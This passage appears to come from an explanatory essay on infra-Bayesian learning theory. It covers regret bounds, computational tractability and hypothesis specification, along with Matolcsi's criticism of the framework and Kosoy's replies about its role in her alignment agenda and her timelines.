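Regret over *N* rounds cannot exceed 2*N*. With ten features, the bound exceeds 2*N* until *N* reaches about 640 million, so it gives no useful guarantee for shorter games. The doctor who adjusts a patient's doses every month has a few hundred rounds at most. Algorithms often do much better than their proven bounds, but only experiments can show by how much.

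Researchers have given running time less attention than regret. Matolcsi wrote in 2023 that Kosoy hoped for approximations that computers could run, but that few people had studied computational complexity because more basic questions were still open. Appel and Kosoy's 2025 algorithm for robust Markov decision processes is not computationally efficient. Kosoy and Pathak focused on tractability in their 2026 paper on robust bandits.

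Finally, someone has to specify the hypotheses. In the 2026 experiments, the designers supplied the payout ranges, the predictor's accuracy and the two kinds of world, and the truth was always among the possibilities they listed. Matolcsi points out that an agent meant to handle a wide variety of situations needs very many hypotheses, which makes learning very slow. If the class of hypotheses is general enough, the prior can't be computed at all, which is also a problem for AIXI. He says partial hypotheses might make it easier to design a reasonable prior, but doesn't think this is obvious.

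Aryal and colleagues list continuous states, large hypothesis classes and function approximation as open problems. Function approximation means using something like a neural network to generalise from the situations an agent has met to similar ones, and most large-scale reinforcement learning depends on it. Their next aims include work on decisions with several steps.

### What the theory is for

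Matolcsi studied infra-Bayesianism for about three months in a fellowship under Kosoy's mentorship and came away mostly critical. He had expected the long technical posts to solve much of the problem they began with. Instead he found many definitions, some conjectures, and very few useful properties that had been proved for infra-Bayesian agents but not for AIXI. On reflection he thought this unsurprising, because the problems are hard and essentially two people had worked on them for a few years. He advised newcomers to try solving the problems in their own way before learning the formalism.

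The theory's difficulty was itself a practical obstacle. Kosoy told him that only three people fully understood the original sequence of posts. The posts listed on LessWrong's *Infra-Bayesianism* page record several attempts to make the theory more widely understood, including a job advertisement in March 2022 for someone to help communicate it, a video series for beginners that September, and a $500 contest in 2023 to explain it in terms of game theory.

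His deeper doubt, which he illustrated with Napoleon, is about the framework's relevance. He expects the first AI systems capable of transforming the world to be collections of crude heuristics, like people, and too far from any ideal for the difference between Bayesian and infra-Bayesian reasoning to matter. Designers could build a system on principles they understood, but he expects opaque training methods to produce powerful AI first.

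In the discussion that followed his criticism, Kosoy called infra-Bayesian reinforcement learning a desideratum, meaning a standard for algorithms to meet, rather than an algorithm to deploy. Running Exp3 over whole policies could satisfy the bare requirement, but that would be blind trial and error, and she wants algorithms that exploit regularities in the world. On AXRP, she says the theory's purpose is to analyze reinforcement learning algorithms theoretically without assuming realizability.

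This analysis is one part of the learning-theoretic agenda. Kosoy believes that agency has a simple mathematical theory, as probability and computational complexity do, and that infra-Bayesian learning is one of its ingredients. Such a theory would also have to explain how an agent can have goals about things other than its own sensory data, a problem that infra-Bayesian physicalism is meant to address. Her model of success is complexity theory, where many central conjectures remain unproven but researchers know what computational complexity is and can determine it for many problems of interest.

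Kosoy thinks researchers need a theory of agents before they can be confident which route to aligned AI is promising. Her best guess at such a route, Physicalist Superimitation, relies on a physicalist agent that works out what people value and acts on it. Matolcsi is extremely wary of any plan to put such an agent in charge because of the monotonicity principle.

Another critic asked how the theory might improve today's AI. He suggested that a version able to compete with large language models would probably be a change to how developers train them, to encourage cautious generalisation in unfamiliar situations. He thought few of the theorems would carry over, and he doubted that results for worlds without traps would help anyone build a safe agent from a language model. Kosoy replied that she doesn't usually regard safer language-model agents as a viable route to aligned AI. She declined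 to discuss heuristic implementations in public because she thinks the information could be dangerous. That may be prudent, but it means outsiders can't judge whether such implementations would work.

Kosoy's answer addresses the complaint that nobody can yet run a large infra-Bayesian agent, since a theory can be valuable long before anyone builds a machine with it. It addresses Matolcsi's doubt about relevance less fully. A theory meant to guide the choice between AI designs has to describe real designs well enough for developers to tell good ones from bad ones. The 2026 experiments don't test this, because their agent was built to follow the theory. The plan also needs time. In the same exchange, Kosoy said that no method was likely to reduce the danger from AI much within two years, but that she thought it more likely than not that more than fifteen years remained. If she is wrong about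 the fifteen years, developers will have to choose their designs before the theory can help them.
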